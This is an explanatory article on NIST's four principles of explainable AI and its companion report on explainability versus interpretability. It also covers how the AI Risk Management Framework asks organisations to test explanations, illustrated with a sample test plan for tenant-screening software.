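# NIST's four principles of explainable AI and how to test systems against them

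## What are NIST's four principles of explainable AI?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to give people the reasons for an AI system's output. Interest in it grew as AI systems began to contribute to medical diagnoses, loan decisions and jail sentences. Many of these systems rely on closed-box models, whose workings a person cannot read directly. In September 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable systems. A system should supply explanations (explanation), its audience should understand them (meaningful), they should correctly reflect how the system works (explanation accuracy), and the system should operate only within its limits (knowledge limits).

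The principles apply only to AI systems that are intended or required by law to be explainable. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) accept that some AI systems may not need explanations.

### From the draft to the final text

NIST is a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce, according to the National Law Review's *NIST Seeking Comments on Draft AI Principles*. It focuses on measurement and cannot compel companies to explain their AI systems. Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020) reports that an executive order of February 2019 directed NIST to plan for AI standards that would, among other things, support public trust in AI. NIST's plan, which followed that August, named explainability as one of seven properties of trustworthy AI, alongside accuracy, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and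 security, according to *Nist Solicits Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

People must agree on what a property is before they can measure it, and researchers used "explainable" in several senses. NIST wrote on the project's web page, *AI Research* (2020), that it eventually aimed to produce a "metrologist's guide" to AI systems that would address the confusing terminology. NIST no longer updates that page.

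NIST published the first draft of the principles in August 2020 as draft NISTIR 8312, part of its series of internal reports. NIST's *Call for Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave the public until 15 October to respond. NIST lists 54 submissions, from technology companies, banks, insurers, campaign groups and private individuals. It then held a virtual workshop on 26–28 January 2021, with panels on explanation across a system's life, the place of explanation in trustworthy AI, and risk management. NIST counted 563 attendees. It published the final report in September 2021.

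The names of the principles survived all this, but the wording did not. The draft versions below follow the extract in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*.

| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Systems deliver evidence or reasons for all outputs | A system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for outputs, processes or both |
| Meaningful | Individual users can understand the explanations | The intended consumers can understand the explanations |
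| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the process that generated the output | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, accurately reflects the system's process, or both |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions of its design *or* when it is confident enough | The system operates only under the conditions of its design *and* when it is confident enough |

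Several of these changes match complaints about the draft. Google (2020) objected to the phrase "all outputs". It argued that it may be impossible to explain fully how a deep neural network reached a particular output, but that people can still learn what they need from a general account of the system, such as a model card (a short document on a model's design, limitations and proper uses). The final text drops "all" and allows explanations of processes. Google also said the draft assumed that every AI system must be explainable, as did the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2020), a trade association. ITI's example of a system that needs no explanation was an app that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait.

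Two organizations also criticized the draft's phrase "individual users." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) doubted that developers could predict each person's experience and prior knowledge, and suggested tailoring explanations to groups such as customers or regulators. The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the draft referred to individuals in one place and user groups in another. The final wording, "intended consumer(s)," can refer to individuals or groups.

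The change from "or" to "and" is the smallest edit, but it may matter most. Read literally, the draft's "or" would have let a system answer a question far outside its domain as long as it was confident, which is a large part of what the principle is meant to prevent. With "and", the system must be both within its domain and confident in its answer.

NIST did not accept ITI's request to replace the word "principles" with "attributes". ITI had argued that policymakers treat principles as settled. The draft had also described five types of explanation: to inform a user, win public acceptance, assist an audit, help developers, or benefit the operator. The Center for Data Innovation thought these were really five circumstances in which someone might want an explanation. The final report replaces them with an account of purpose and style, although its abstract still refers to "five categories of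 explanation".

### The four principles in turn

The principles depend on three definitions. Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". An output is the outcome of a task or an action that the system takes, such as a loan approval, a list of recommended films or the navigation of a self-driving car. The draft treated an output only as the result of a query. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit organisation, asked NIST to add actions because an AI agent pursuing a goal produces a stream of them rather than a single answer. Process means the procedures, design and workflow behind the system, including its documentation and information about the data that went into it.

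A system meets the **explanation** principle if it supplies any evidence, support or reasoning. The principle sets no standard of quality, so the explanation may be wrong, uninformative or unintelligible. A lender's software that attached the same stock sentence to every refusal would arguably pass. NIST defined the principle broadly to cover many kinds of system, and left quality to the other principles.

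The **Meaningful** principle requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation, so the same explanation can pass with one audience and fail with another. Understanding depends on people's prior knowledge, psychological differences between them and what they want the explanation for. It also changes as they gain experience with a system. A developer looking for a fault needs a different explanation from a regulator checking compliance. When NIST announced the draft, P. Jonathon Phillips, the report's lead author, used a comparison from *Star Trek*. He said a doctor using a diagnostic system may want Spock's technical reasons for a treatment, while the patient may prefer Kirk's account of how it would affect his life. Across audiences, people tend to find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not do something else.

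**Explanation accuracy** requires an explanation to reflect correctly why the system produced its output or how the system works. It differs from decision accuracy, which is whether the output itself is right. A system might correctly predict that a borrower will default but give a false account of why, or make a bad prediction and describe its faulty reasoning exactly. Researchers have standard measures of decision accuracy, but in 2021 they were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

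The Center for Data Innovation complained that decision accuracy matters more for trust. It cited an experiment in which 327 participants judged systems that detect offensive tweets. In the most accurate systems, any explanation lowered trust, whether or not it was correct, and no explanation made people trust an inaccurate system. This is a good reason not to count on explanations to win users' trust, but it does not count against the principle, because an explanation can be false whether or not anyone trusts it.

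**Knowledge limits.** A system should identify cases it was not designed for and cases in which its answer would be unreliable, and withhold judgment in both. Phillips and colleagues illustrate this with a bird species classifier whose replies in such cases serve as both answer and explanation. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the input is outside the system's domain, and the system should reply that it found no bird and so cannot answer. If the picture shows a bird but is so blurred that the confidence of the most likely answer falls below an internal threshold, the system can reply that it found a bird but the image is too poor to identify the species.

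The Future of Life Institute thought this was perhaps the most important of the four principles, and that other discussions of explainable AI often neglect it. Two objections to it have some force. Hyatt (2020), commenting as an individual, argued that silence is not always the best response to doubt. A system could reply that the blurred bird is probably one of a few species and give a probability for each. Such a reply is useful if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system turns out to be right. The final text keeps the confidence threshold and does not explicitly provide for such answers. The Center for Data Innovation argued that developers cannot foresee every use of their software, and that only the operator who deploys a system can verify that it is working under the intended conditions.

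### How the principles pull against each other

Explanation accuracy and meaningfulness often conflict. A full account of a system's processing may be useless to most of its audience, while a short, clear one leaves things out. Google gave the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An explanation that traced an output through all of them would be incomprehensible and would take too much computation to produce each time. Phillips and colleagues compare the problem to that of a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding differently to a colleague, to an undergraduate, and to friends and parents. They therefore allow flexibility in measuring explanation accuracy.

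NIST uses the US National Weather Service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" as an example of justifiably sacrificing detail for brevity. "Take Action!" is the alert, and "Tornado Warning" is the explanation. Almost anyone can understand it and act quickly, but it doesn't explain why forecasters issued the warning, and on some measures it would score poorly for accuracy. NIST considers brevity right in this case, although a little more information might help with people who have learned to ignore warnings after too many false alarms. An engineer debugging a system, by contrast, needs a long technical account of its internal steps and time to read it.

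The choice between such explanations is a choice of style, in which NIST distinguishes three elements:

- **Detail** runs from sparse ("system processes slowed because of overheating") to extensive, such as a full report on the system.
- **Interaction** has three levels. A declarative explanation answers one fixed question, as when a loan system always prints its reasons. In a one-way interaction the person can choose what to ask. In a two-way interaction the system can also put questions back.
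- **Format** may be graphical, verbal or an alert. A siren of a particular pitch can count as an explanation, and it reaches people who were not paying attention.

Phillips and colleagues knew of no two-way explanations in 2021. Chatbots have since made such exchanges common, but a chatbot's explanation of its own output may not be accurate.

### Where explanations come from

Explanations also differ in how people produce them. A self-interpretable model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. The usual example is a short decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions. Some researchers hold that such models sacrifice accuracy for clarity, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases they don't have to.

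A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Often the method only requires the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, without access to the model's internals.

A local explanation covers a single decision or a small set of them. A global explanation describes the whole model, often using a simpler model that approximates it. A decision tree can provide both, because a reader can study the entire tree or follow one case through it.

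Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. A loan applicant might learn, for example, that income contributed a lot to the decision and account age contributed little. Two common methods are LIME, which runs the model on inputs similar to the one being explained and fits a simple model to the results, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Counterfactual explanation, another common post-hoc method, describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision.

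### Risks, and the absence of a pass mark

Explanations can also do harm. The first danger NIST raises is that they can expose proprietary details. One explanation may reveal little, but a person who collects many of them, through repeated queries or a long exchange, could work out how the system operates. More meaningful explanations may reveal more, and even statements about a system's limits provide some information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed that companies might in some cases disclose explanations to a few experts or regulators rather than to the public.

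People may ignore an explanation they cannot follow, or fail to recognise it as one. An inaccurate explanation is worse because people may act on it. Phillips and colleagues describe a face examiner who receives guidance from an algorithm on which parts of two faces to compare. The guidance improves the examiner's judgment if it is accurate, but could lead to the wrong match if it is not. In court, a false account of how an algorithm predicted that a defendant would be arrested again could cause a miscarriage of justice.

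Each organisation decides how much of this risk to accept and what counts as good enough. NIST sets no minimum score for any principle and no rule for trading one against another, and it expects practical needs to influence how the principles are addressed "(or dismissed)". The report reviews ways to measure meaningfulness and explanation accuracy but none for knowledge limits, on which NIST had found little work. ITI had urged NIST to go further and declare that the principles were not ready to be a basis for testing or certification, because they were not quantifiable and a certificate might give false confidence. When the draft appeared, Phillips told NIST's news office, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

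## How does NIST distinguish explaining a system from interpreting its output?

In April 2021, five months before it finalised the four principles, NIST published a companion report on how people make sense of AI systems, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021). Broniatowski argues that explainability and interpretability are separate requirements, although computer scientists often use the terms interchangeably. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation conveys to a person what the output means for a decision. NIST later included this distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework.

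Broniatowski gives the example of a car whose "check engine" light comes on. The explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. The driver can act without knowing about the fuel flow, but the mechanic needs that information to repair the fault. Broniatowski therefore judges an explanation by whether it matches the system's implementation, and an interpretation by whether it serves the purpose for which people use the system.

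Phillips and colleagues define an explanation broadly enough to cover both explaining a system and interpreting its output, so their four principles do not separate the two. Their Explanation Accuracy principle best fits what Broniatowski calls explanations, because these can be checked against the system's mechanism. What he calls interpretations relate more to the Meaningful principle.

### The same recommendation in both forms

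Broniatowski works through a system that advises a physician on whether to prescribe antibiotics for an upper respiratory infection. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each symptom a weight, adds up the weights of the symptoms the patient has, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x records a symptom, such as fever, cough or swollen lymph nodes, and each b is a weight that the model learned from earlier patients. In the example, the model calculates a 5–10% probability that the illness is bacterial, and the system recommends neither antibiotics nor further tests.

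The explanation gives only the weights, the patient's symptoms, and the calculation. A physician could check the arithmetic but would still have to decide whether 5–10% is low enough to send the patient home without a prescription.

From the interpretation, the physician learns that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, that they could cause uncomfortable side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm other people by promoting resistance. The interpretation leaves out the weights and connects the number to things that physicians and patients care about. An experienced physician can still disagree, and might prescribe antibiotics anyway because this patient is especially prone to bacterial infection, or simply as a precaution.

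The distinction is less clear in his other example, a rental application. An algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant who has no rental history. The explanation consists of the model's coefficients and a score below the threshold. The interpretation is that the missing history makes the applicant look risky, and that the remedy is to build one. But Broniatowski also imagines a landlord who says that the application failed because people without a rental history are a higher risk, and he classes that statement as a causal explanation, so much the same statement can apparently be either an explanation or an interpretation.

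The overlap matters because an interpretation that advises someone on what to change is useful only if the explanation behind it is accurate. If something else in the file lowered the score, the applicant could spend a year building a rental history for nothing. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, addresses the same problem by requiring lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors they actually considered.

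### Gist and verbatim

Broniatowski takes the distinction from fuzzy-trace theory, psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people encode the same information in several forms in parallel. The verbatim representation is a detailed, literal record, such as "a 6.1342% chance of rain". The gist is the bottom-line meaning, such as "essentially no chance of rain", and people do not derive it from the verbatim record. When they make a decision, they prefer the least precise representation that still makes a meaningful distinction between their options.

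The coarsest gists are categorical and separate "some" from "none". Ordinal gists separate "more" from "less". People turn to exact values only when neither is enough. Researchers who accept the theory design their questions around these distinctions. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, a 2025 study of influenza vaccination, asked people to rate the vaccine's risks as none, low, medium or high rather than give a number.

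If people encode meaning and detail in parallel, rather than deriving meaning from detail, a user may follow every step of a description of how a system works and still not know what to do. A developer therefore can't rely on a clear description of the mechanism to make the system's output meaningful.

Broniatowski illustrates the levels with four hypothetical models that detect malicious accounts on a social media platform. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that a model classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious accounts that the model flags. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number.

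| Measure | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | k-nearest-neighbour | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.267 | 0.907 | 0.524 | 0.732 |
| Precision | 0.563 | 0.859 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Recall | 0.897 | 0.617 | 0.637 | 0.716 |
| F1 | 0.692 | 0.718 | 0.722 | 0.834 |

A computer scientist who knows that the two classes are equally common would see that the k-nearest-neighbour model barely beats a coin toss, so its categorical gist is "essentially no accuracy". Reversing all of the naive Bayes model's answers would make them right 73.3% of the time, so its gist is "some accuracy", even though it appears to be the worse model. A novice comparing the raw figures would probably miss that. An ordinal gist separates the three remaining models, since logistic regression has "more" accuracy than the others.

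Someone applying a verbatim rule, such as choosing the highest F1 score, would pick the support vector machine. Broniatowski thinks an expert would suspect a fault in it because its precision is perfect. On this platform, wrongly removing an innocent account does more harm than missing a malicious one, so the expert might choose logistic regression, which has the next-best precision.

The figures cannot all be correct. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious accounts. With a recall of 0.897, Naive Bayes catches 897 of them. With a precision of 0.563, those 897 are 56.3% of the accounts it flags, so it also flags about 696 innocent ones. It classifies 897 of these 1,696 or so accounts correctly, an accuracy of 52.9%. Any other innocent accounts would be ones it correctly left unflagged, which would raise its accuracy, so the accuracy cannot be 26.7%. The k-nearest-neighbour figures are also inconsistent,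 because the model's precision and recall require an accuracy of at least 56.5%.

So the table illustrates what a gist is, but it is not evidence that relying on gists leads to better choices. If anything, it slightly supports verbatim checking, because the expert cleverly reinterprets 26.7% as 73.3% but misses an error that multiplication exposes.

### Why one measure does not suit everyone

People differ in how much detail they can use and want, and Broniatowski draws on research into several of these differences. Numeracy, or mathematical ability, helps people make sense of percentages and fractions. People who score highly on need for cognition, a preference for mental effort, tend to answer differently worded versions of the same problem more consistently. Experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least within their own field. NASA engineers, for example, sort decisions about launching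 cargo missions into "costly" and "costless".

A developer who knows machine learning but not medicine can use a detailed explanation to check that a diagnostic system meets its accuracy target, without understanding what that target means for patients. A physician may understand what the target means for patients but be unable to use the explanation to check that the system meets it. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability or explainability applies to everyone, though it may be possible to define one for a particular audience, based on the skills and traits its members are likely to have.

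It is less clear which traits matter. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, studied need for cognition in people making decisions with an AI system's help. *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a summary by their research group, CG3HCI, reports no significant difference between high and low scorers in accuracy, cognitive load or the information they prioritised. The researchers had expected a difference, and suggest that the task's complexity may have outweighed personal preference. An organisation that tailors explanations would probably do better to start with what its users know than with their personalities.

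Broniatowski argues that even models developers regard as simple, such as a short list of rules or a linear model, are not interpretable in themselves, because a reader has to know how they work and what their terms mean. One of his examples is a model of pneumonia risk built so that people could inspect the effect of each factor separately. It showed that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment improved their chances. Recognising that the pattern was misleading took medical knowledge, and even a physician with that knowledge would not learn from the model how to treat the next patient.

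### Other researchers' terms

Rudin, who argues for using simple models instead of explaining complex ones, distinguishes interpretable from explainable models by how they are built, whereas Broniatowski distinguishes between two things a person can understand about a system. He quotes her definition of an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what people know about the domain. An explainable model, in her sense, is a closed box with a second model added to explain its behaviour.

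Rudin and Broniatowski use the two terms in nearly opposite ways. Rudin would call a short decision tree interpretable because a person can follow how it works. Broniatowski would call that tree explainable, and interpretable only if the person using it also understands what its output means for the decision at hand. They might not if the tree is full of unfamiliar laboratory values.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present" a system's output in terms a human can understand. Like Broniatowski's definition, theirs depends on the audience, but it cannot separate explaining from interpreting because it makes explaining part of interpretability. Researchers who examine the internal computations of neural networks also call their field interpretability, often "mechanistic interpretability". By NIST's definitions, they are working on explainability,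 because they try to describe the mechanism.

None of these usages is wrong, but a buyer who asks for an "interpretable" system could receive a decision tree, a plain-language summary or a study of a network's internals. A contract or test plan is safer if it specifies whether the user should be able to trace the output to its causes or to act on it sensibly.

Broniatowski suggests a "grey-box" model, which would justify a decision by referring to the system's purpose without setting out the whole mechanism. He compares it to an expert who can give reasons for a decision but cannot describe every step that led to it. But an expert's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and the same could be true of a grey-box system.

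### How strong is the evidence for the theory?

Broniatowski describes fuzzy-trace theory as simpler and more predictive than its competitors. Much of the dispute concerns framing effects, in which people change their choice when the wording changes but the facts do not. In the classic problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People usually prefer the certain option. When the same programmes are described as 400 people dying for certain or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, people usually prefer the gamble.

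Prospect theory, the best-known rival, attributes this to the way people value gains and losses. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* gives a version in which a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of the same size is worth −2.25 times as much. Leaving aside the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106, and the gamble about 93. For deaths, the certain loss is worth about −439 and the gamble about −418, so the gamble becomes the better choice. Fuzzy-trace theory explains the choices without such a curve, because "some people saved" is better than "some saved or none saved", and "some die or none die" is better than "some die".

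Prospect theory predicts that deleting the words "no people will be saved" and the matching phrase about deaths will not change the framing effect, because an outcome of zero adds nothing to its sums. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the effect will disappear, because the deletion removes the contrast between some and none. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, report that such changes can amplify, eliminate or reverse the effect, which prospect theory cannot explain.

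They also found evidence against fuzzy-trace theory. When they described both options completely, giving the numbers saved and not saved, the framing effect fell to half its usual size but did not vanish. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, confirmed this with 1,697 participants, of whom 477 chose between fully described options. A rival theory, the explicated valence account, is based on whether a description mentions the good side of an option, the bad side or both. In DeKay and Dou's comparison of five models on the larger sample, a version of that account fitted the choices best, and two versions of fuzzy-trace theory came third and fifth.

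NIST's distinction can still hold despite this, because in both accounts broad categories influence choices more than exact numbers do. Mathematical skill doesn't seem to protect people from framing effects either. Reyna, Roue and colleagues, in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (2025), found them even among highly numerate accountants. But framing also makes designing for gist risky, because whoever chooses between equally true statements, such as "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die", can steer the decision.

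Studies of AI and other automated tools provide more direct evidence, though less of it. In a small pilot, *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) found that users' ratings of interpretability and explainability formed separate factors. In *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024) asked 205 online workers to judge whether a web link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Everyone read a tutorial on how the tool calculated its statistics, and some also read a second tutorial giving the "bottom line" on what the statistics meant. Those who read both were better at distinguishing an uncoordinated link from the others. The effect was small, and the second tutorial also made people more suspicious of an ambiguous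 link.

That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gist, because only the bottom-line tutorial told people how to make the judgment. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, came closer to a fair comparison by having a chatbot summarise the same kind of user notes in either gist or verbatim form. In their preliminary study of 54 people, summaries improved accuracy when information arrived in random order, but the two forms did not differ significantly.

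### The antibiotic-prescribing study

Some of the better evidence that professionals act on gist comes from medicine. *Gist Representations and Decision-Making Processes Affecting Antibiotic Prescribing for Children* (Marti, Hamdy and Broniatowski, 2022) found that clinicians' gists mediated their decisions about ear infections. *Comparing GPs’ antibiotic prescribing decisions to a clinical prediction rule* found that 51% of the prescriptions British general practitioners chose were unnecessary by their own estimates of risk. Something other than those estimates was driving the decisions, perhaps a gist such as "better safe than sorry". But the study did not measure gists, and worry about complaints could produce the same pattern.

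The slide deck *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, proposes a test that would combine these ideas. Medical students, residents and senior physicians would advise on hypothetical emergency patients with the help of a model. One patient is a 39-year-old woman who has had a cough, fever and shaking chills for nine days. The models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, come from an earlier study at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore.

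Participants would fall into seven groups. For each of the two models, one group would receive a verbatim explanation, another a gist from a computer scientist's perspective, and another a gist from a clinician's perspective. The seventh group would have no model. Everyone would see eight patients in random order, one for each combination of whether the prescribing guideline favours antibiotics, whether a physician reasoning from gist would prescribe them, and whether the model recommends them. Because these sources sometimes conflict, the researchers could work out which one a participant was following.

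The team would also ask participants to rate how well they could interpret and explain the model. The two self-report scales have Cronbach's alphas of 0.90 and 0.94. This statistic rises towards 1 as answers to the items on a scale agree more closely with one another, so the high scores show only that the answers were consistent. A person who had confidently misunderstood the model would answer just as consistently, and Broniatowski and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports cannot reveal a misinterpretation. They do not state which sample produced the figures.

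Their second measure is how often participants agree with the model, on the assumption that people follow a model more when they can interpret and explain it. But they also expect people with a poor grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong. If both are true, high agreement could reflect either good or poor understanding. The third measure, whether participants endorse particular statements of the gist, should help distinguish the two.

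When the team presented the slides, it had not yet finalised the scenarios and the survey or run a pilot. It does not appear to have published any results since.

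## What does NIST ask organisations to test?

NIST drew on both reports for its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), in which it advises organisations on the risks of the AI systems they build, buy or use. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the project's web page (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*). The framework is voluntary, and NIST offers it to organisations of all sizes and in all sectors (*Executive Summary*, 2023).

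NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom the system affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system, and under Manage, it acts on the results, which can include withdrawing the system. Each function contains numbered provisions, and organisations can choose which to use. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each one.

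### Explaining a model under Measure 2.9

In Measure 2.9, the main provision on explanations, NIST asks organisations to explain, validate and document their models, and to interpret the models' output in context. According to *Measure*, NIST's Playbook page for this function, transparency can answer what happened, explainability can answer how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can answer why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

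Suppose that screening software advises a landlord to refuse an applicant. A log might show what happened, which is that the software read a credit report and an eviction record and returned a score of 41. The weights that the model gave to each item show how it reached that score. The applicant may only want to know why, and the answer could be that the eviction record led to the advice and that there is a way to dispute the record.

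The split between how and why follows Broniatowski's, and the two overlap here as they do there, because the reason given to an applicant is also a claim about the model. An organisation that treats such reasons only as a matter of interpretability might just ask readers whether they understood them. It should also check the reasons against the model.

NIST's suggested actions begin with choosing inherently explainable models "when possible or available". Its examples include decision trees, rule-based models and generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input. NIST does not specify how much predictive accuracy an organisation should give up for a model that people can interpret. In NIST's view, measurement can show the size of that trade-off, but the choice depends on the values at stake.

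For other models, the Playbook recommends several explanation methods, such as visualisations, feature attribution and model extraction, in which a developer trains a simpler model to imitate the original. If two methods disagree, at least one of them may be misleading. Two methods can also share a flaw, so agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Before deployment, an organisation should ask users and affected people whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. Applicants are good judges of the last two. They can also spot a factual mistake, such as an eviction that happened to someone else. But they cannot see whether the model relied on that eviction, so their feedback cannot establish that an explanation is accurate.

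NIST asks organisations to keep testing after launch because models change, especially those that adjust to new data. It also asks them to document the model's type, inputs, training data and decision thresholds, and its error rates for different demographic groups.

### The properties of an explanation

Because explanations may not summarise a complex system accurately, NIST suggests testing them for several properties besides interpretability. It lists these without defining them. In common usage they mean roughly the following:

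- Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour, either around one case (local) or across all cases (global).
- Consistency means that the same case gets the same explanation each time, and that similar cases get similar ones. LIME can fail here because it samples inputs at random.
- Robustness means that a trivial change to the input does not overturn the explanation. An extra dollar of income should not change the main reason from "income" to "rental history" if the score barely moves.
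- Ambiguity is a defect. An explanation made of rules is ambiguous if one rule implies that the model would accept an applicant and another implies that it would refuse the same person.
- Interactivity is the reader's ability to ask further questions.
- Resistance to manipulation means that nobody can make the explanations look respectable while the decisions stay the same. The Playbook's reading list includes a paper by Slack and colleagues on fooling LIME and SHAP in this way.

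Local and global fidelity can differ widely. A simple decision tree that imitates a screening model might agree with it on 950 of 1,000 applications, a global fidelity of 95%. But all 50 disagreements could fall among the 60 applicants with eviction records, who may be the people most likely to need an explanation. The tree would then match the model for only 10 of those 60.

Good results on the other properties cannot make up for poor fidelity. If software gave low income as the reason for every refusal, its explanations would be consistent, robust and easy to understand, but wrong for everyone refused for another reason. Averaging the results into a single "explainability score" could hide these errors.

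### Where the four principles fit

The framework's provisions do not match the four principles one to one. The explanation principle corresponds to Measure 2.9, for which the Playbook also calls for audit logs.

Measure 2.8, on transparency and accountability, is the closest match for the Meaningful principle. NIST suggests testing explanations "for calibration with different audiences", including operators, end users, decision makers and the people whom decisions affect. Calibration here seems to mean fitting the explanation to its audience, rather than matching confidence to results. The same action mentions recourse, so an explanation should also help people challenge a decision. Under Measure 2.2, participants in such tests should represent the relevant population.

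Explanation accuracy depends almost entirely on Measure 2.9, and within it mainly on fidelity.

Two provisions mention knowledge limits by name, but neither fully covers the principle. Map 2.2 calls for organisations to document the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. Measure 2.6 calls for them to show that the system can "fail safely" if someone operates it beyond those limits. The original principle also requires the system itself to withhold its answer when it is beyond its knowledge limits. Measure 2.6 is about safety, which NIST defines in terms of danger to life, health, property or the environment, so a landlord could reasonably conclude that wrongly refusing a tenant is not a safety failure and skip the test.

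In Measure 1.1, which applies to all four principles, NIST asks organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document any risk or characteristic they will not or cannot measure. A company can therefore follow the framework without testing explanation accuracy, as long as it records and justifies the omission. This is lenient, but an auditor or buyer can at least question the record.

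### A sample test plan for tenant screening

The plan below applies NIST's provisions to software used by a hypothetical company that rents out several thousand flats. The software reads each application, a credit report and court eviction records. It then produces a score from 0 to 100, recommends that staff accept, review or refuse the applicant, and prints the main reasons.

| Principle | What to test | On whom or what | What to record |
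|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Whether every recommendation comes with specific reasons and a log entry | Past applications, including acceptances, reviews, refusals and errors | Missing reasons, stock sentences and gaps in the log |
| Meaningful | Whether readers can tell what counted against an applicant and what the applicant can do next | Applicants, leasing staff and the people who handle appeals | Answers by group, common misreadings and the exact wording shown |
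| Explanation accuracy | Whether the stated reasons are the ones that moved the score | The model, using past applications and altered copies of them | Fidelity by outcome and group, conflicts between methods, and reasons that had no effect |
| Knowledge limits | Whether the software withholds a score when it has no sound basis for one | Ordinary applications, unusual ones that experts construct, and the staff who take over | Unusual cases scored anyway, ordinary cases withheld, and what staff did next |

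The test of meaning should use people like the company's real applicants, including those with disabilities or limited English. Under Measure 2.2, NIST recommends informed consent and compensation where an organisation's or discipline's rules require them. Each participant could read a refusal letter and say what the main reason was and what the applicant could do about it, rather than rate the letter's clarity.

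Testers need to run the model to check explanation accuracy. Suppose it gives an applicant 41 points, the pass mark is 60, and the letter gives a short rental history as the reason. The testers lengthen the history from one year to five, and the score stays at 41. They restore the original history and delete an eviction record, and the score rises to 70. The letter's reason now looks false, but these results aren't conclusive because inputs can interact. A longer history might count only for people without an eviction record, so the testers would also change inputs together.

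An accurate explanation can describe an unfair decision. Under Measure 2.11, NIST names credit scores and ZIP codes as inputs that may stand in for demographic groups. If the model relies on ZIP codes, an accurate explanation should reveal it, and the company then has to judge whether that reliance is acceptable. It should report that judgement separately from whether the explanation is accurate.

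The unusual applications might come from people who have no credit file, have income from abroad, or share a name with someone in the eviction records. The company also needs to count the ordinary applications that the software sends to staff, because otherwise software that sent every application to staff would get full marks.

Once the system is in use, staff overrides, complaints and successful appeals provide evidence that no trial could. Measures 2.8 and 3.3 cover these records. The company should repeat the whole plan whenever the vendor updates the model or the source of the eviction data changes.

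Measure 1.3 recommends assessors who are independent or who did not build the system. If the company bought the software, it may not be able to run the model. It could still test the letters on applicants, but it would need the vendor's cooperation to test whether the letters are true. It should secure that cooperation before signing the contract. If the vendor refuses, the company should record under Measure 1.1 that it has not measured explanation accuracy.

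### What the organisation must decide alone

NIST leaves the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values" to human judgment. The company must therefore decide whether 95% fidelity is enough, and whether the system passes if 80% of applicants name the right reason.

It must also choose the number of participants, which affects how precise the result is. If 40 of 50 applicants answer correctly, the score is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. With 400 applicants and the same score, the margin is about 4 points. But if only 40 of those 400 have limited English, the margin for that group is still about 12 points. A company that wants a more precise score for that group would have to recruit more of its members than a random sample of applicants would include.

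The framework also has no reference method. A laboratory can check its scales against a weight of known mass, but NIST provides no equivalent set of models with known reasons for their decisions. One vendor might measure fidelity across all applications and another only among refusals, and both could advertise 95% fidelity. A buyer could not compare the two figures without knowing how each vendor ran its test.

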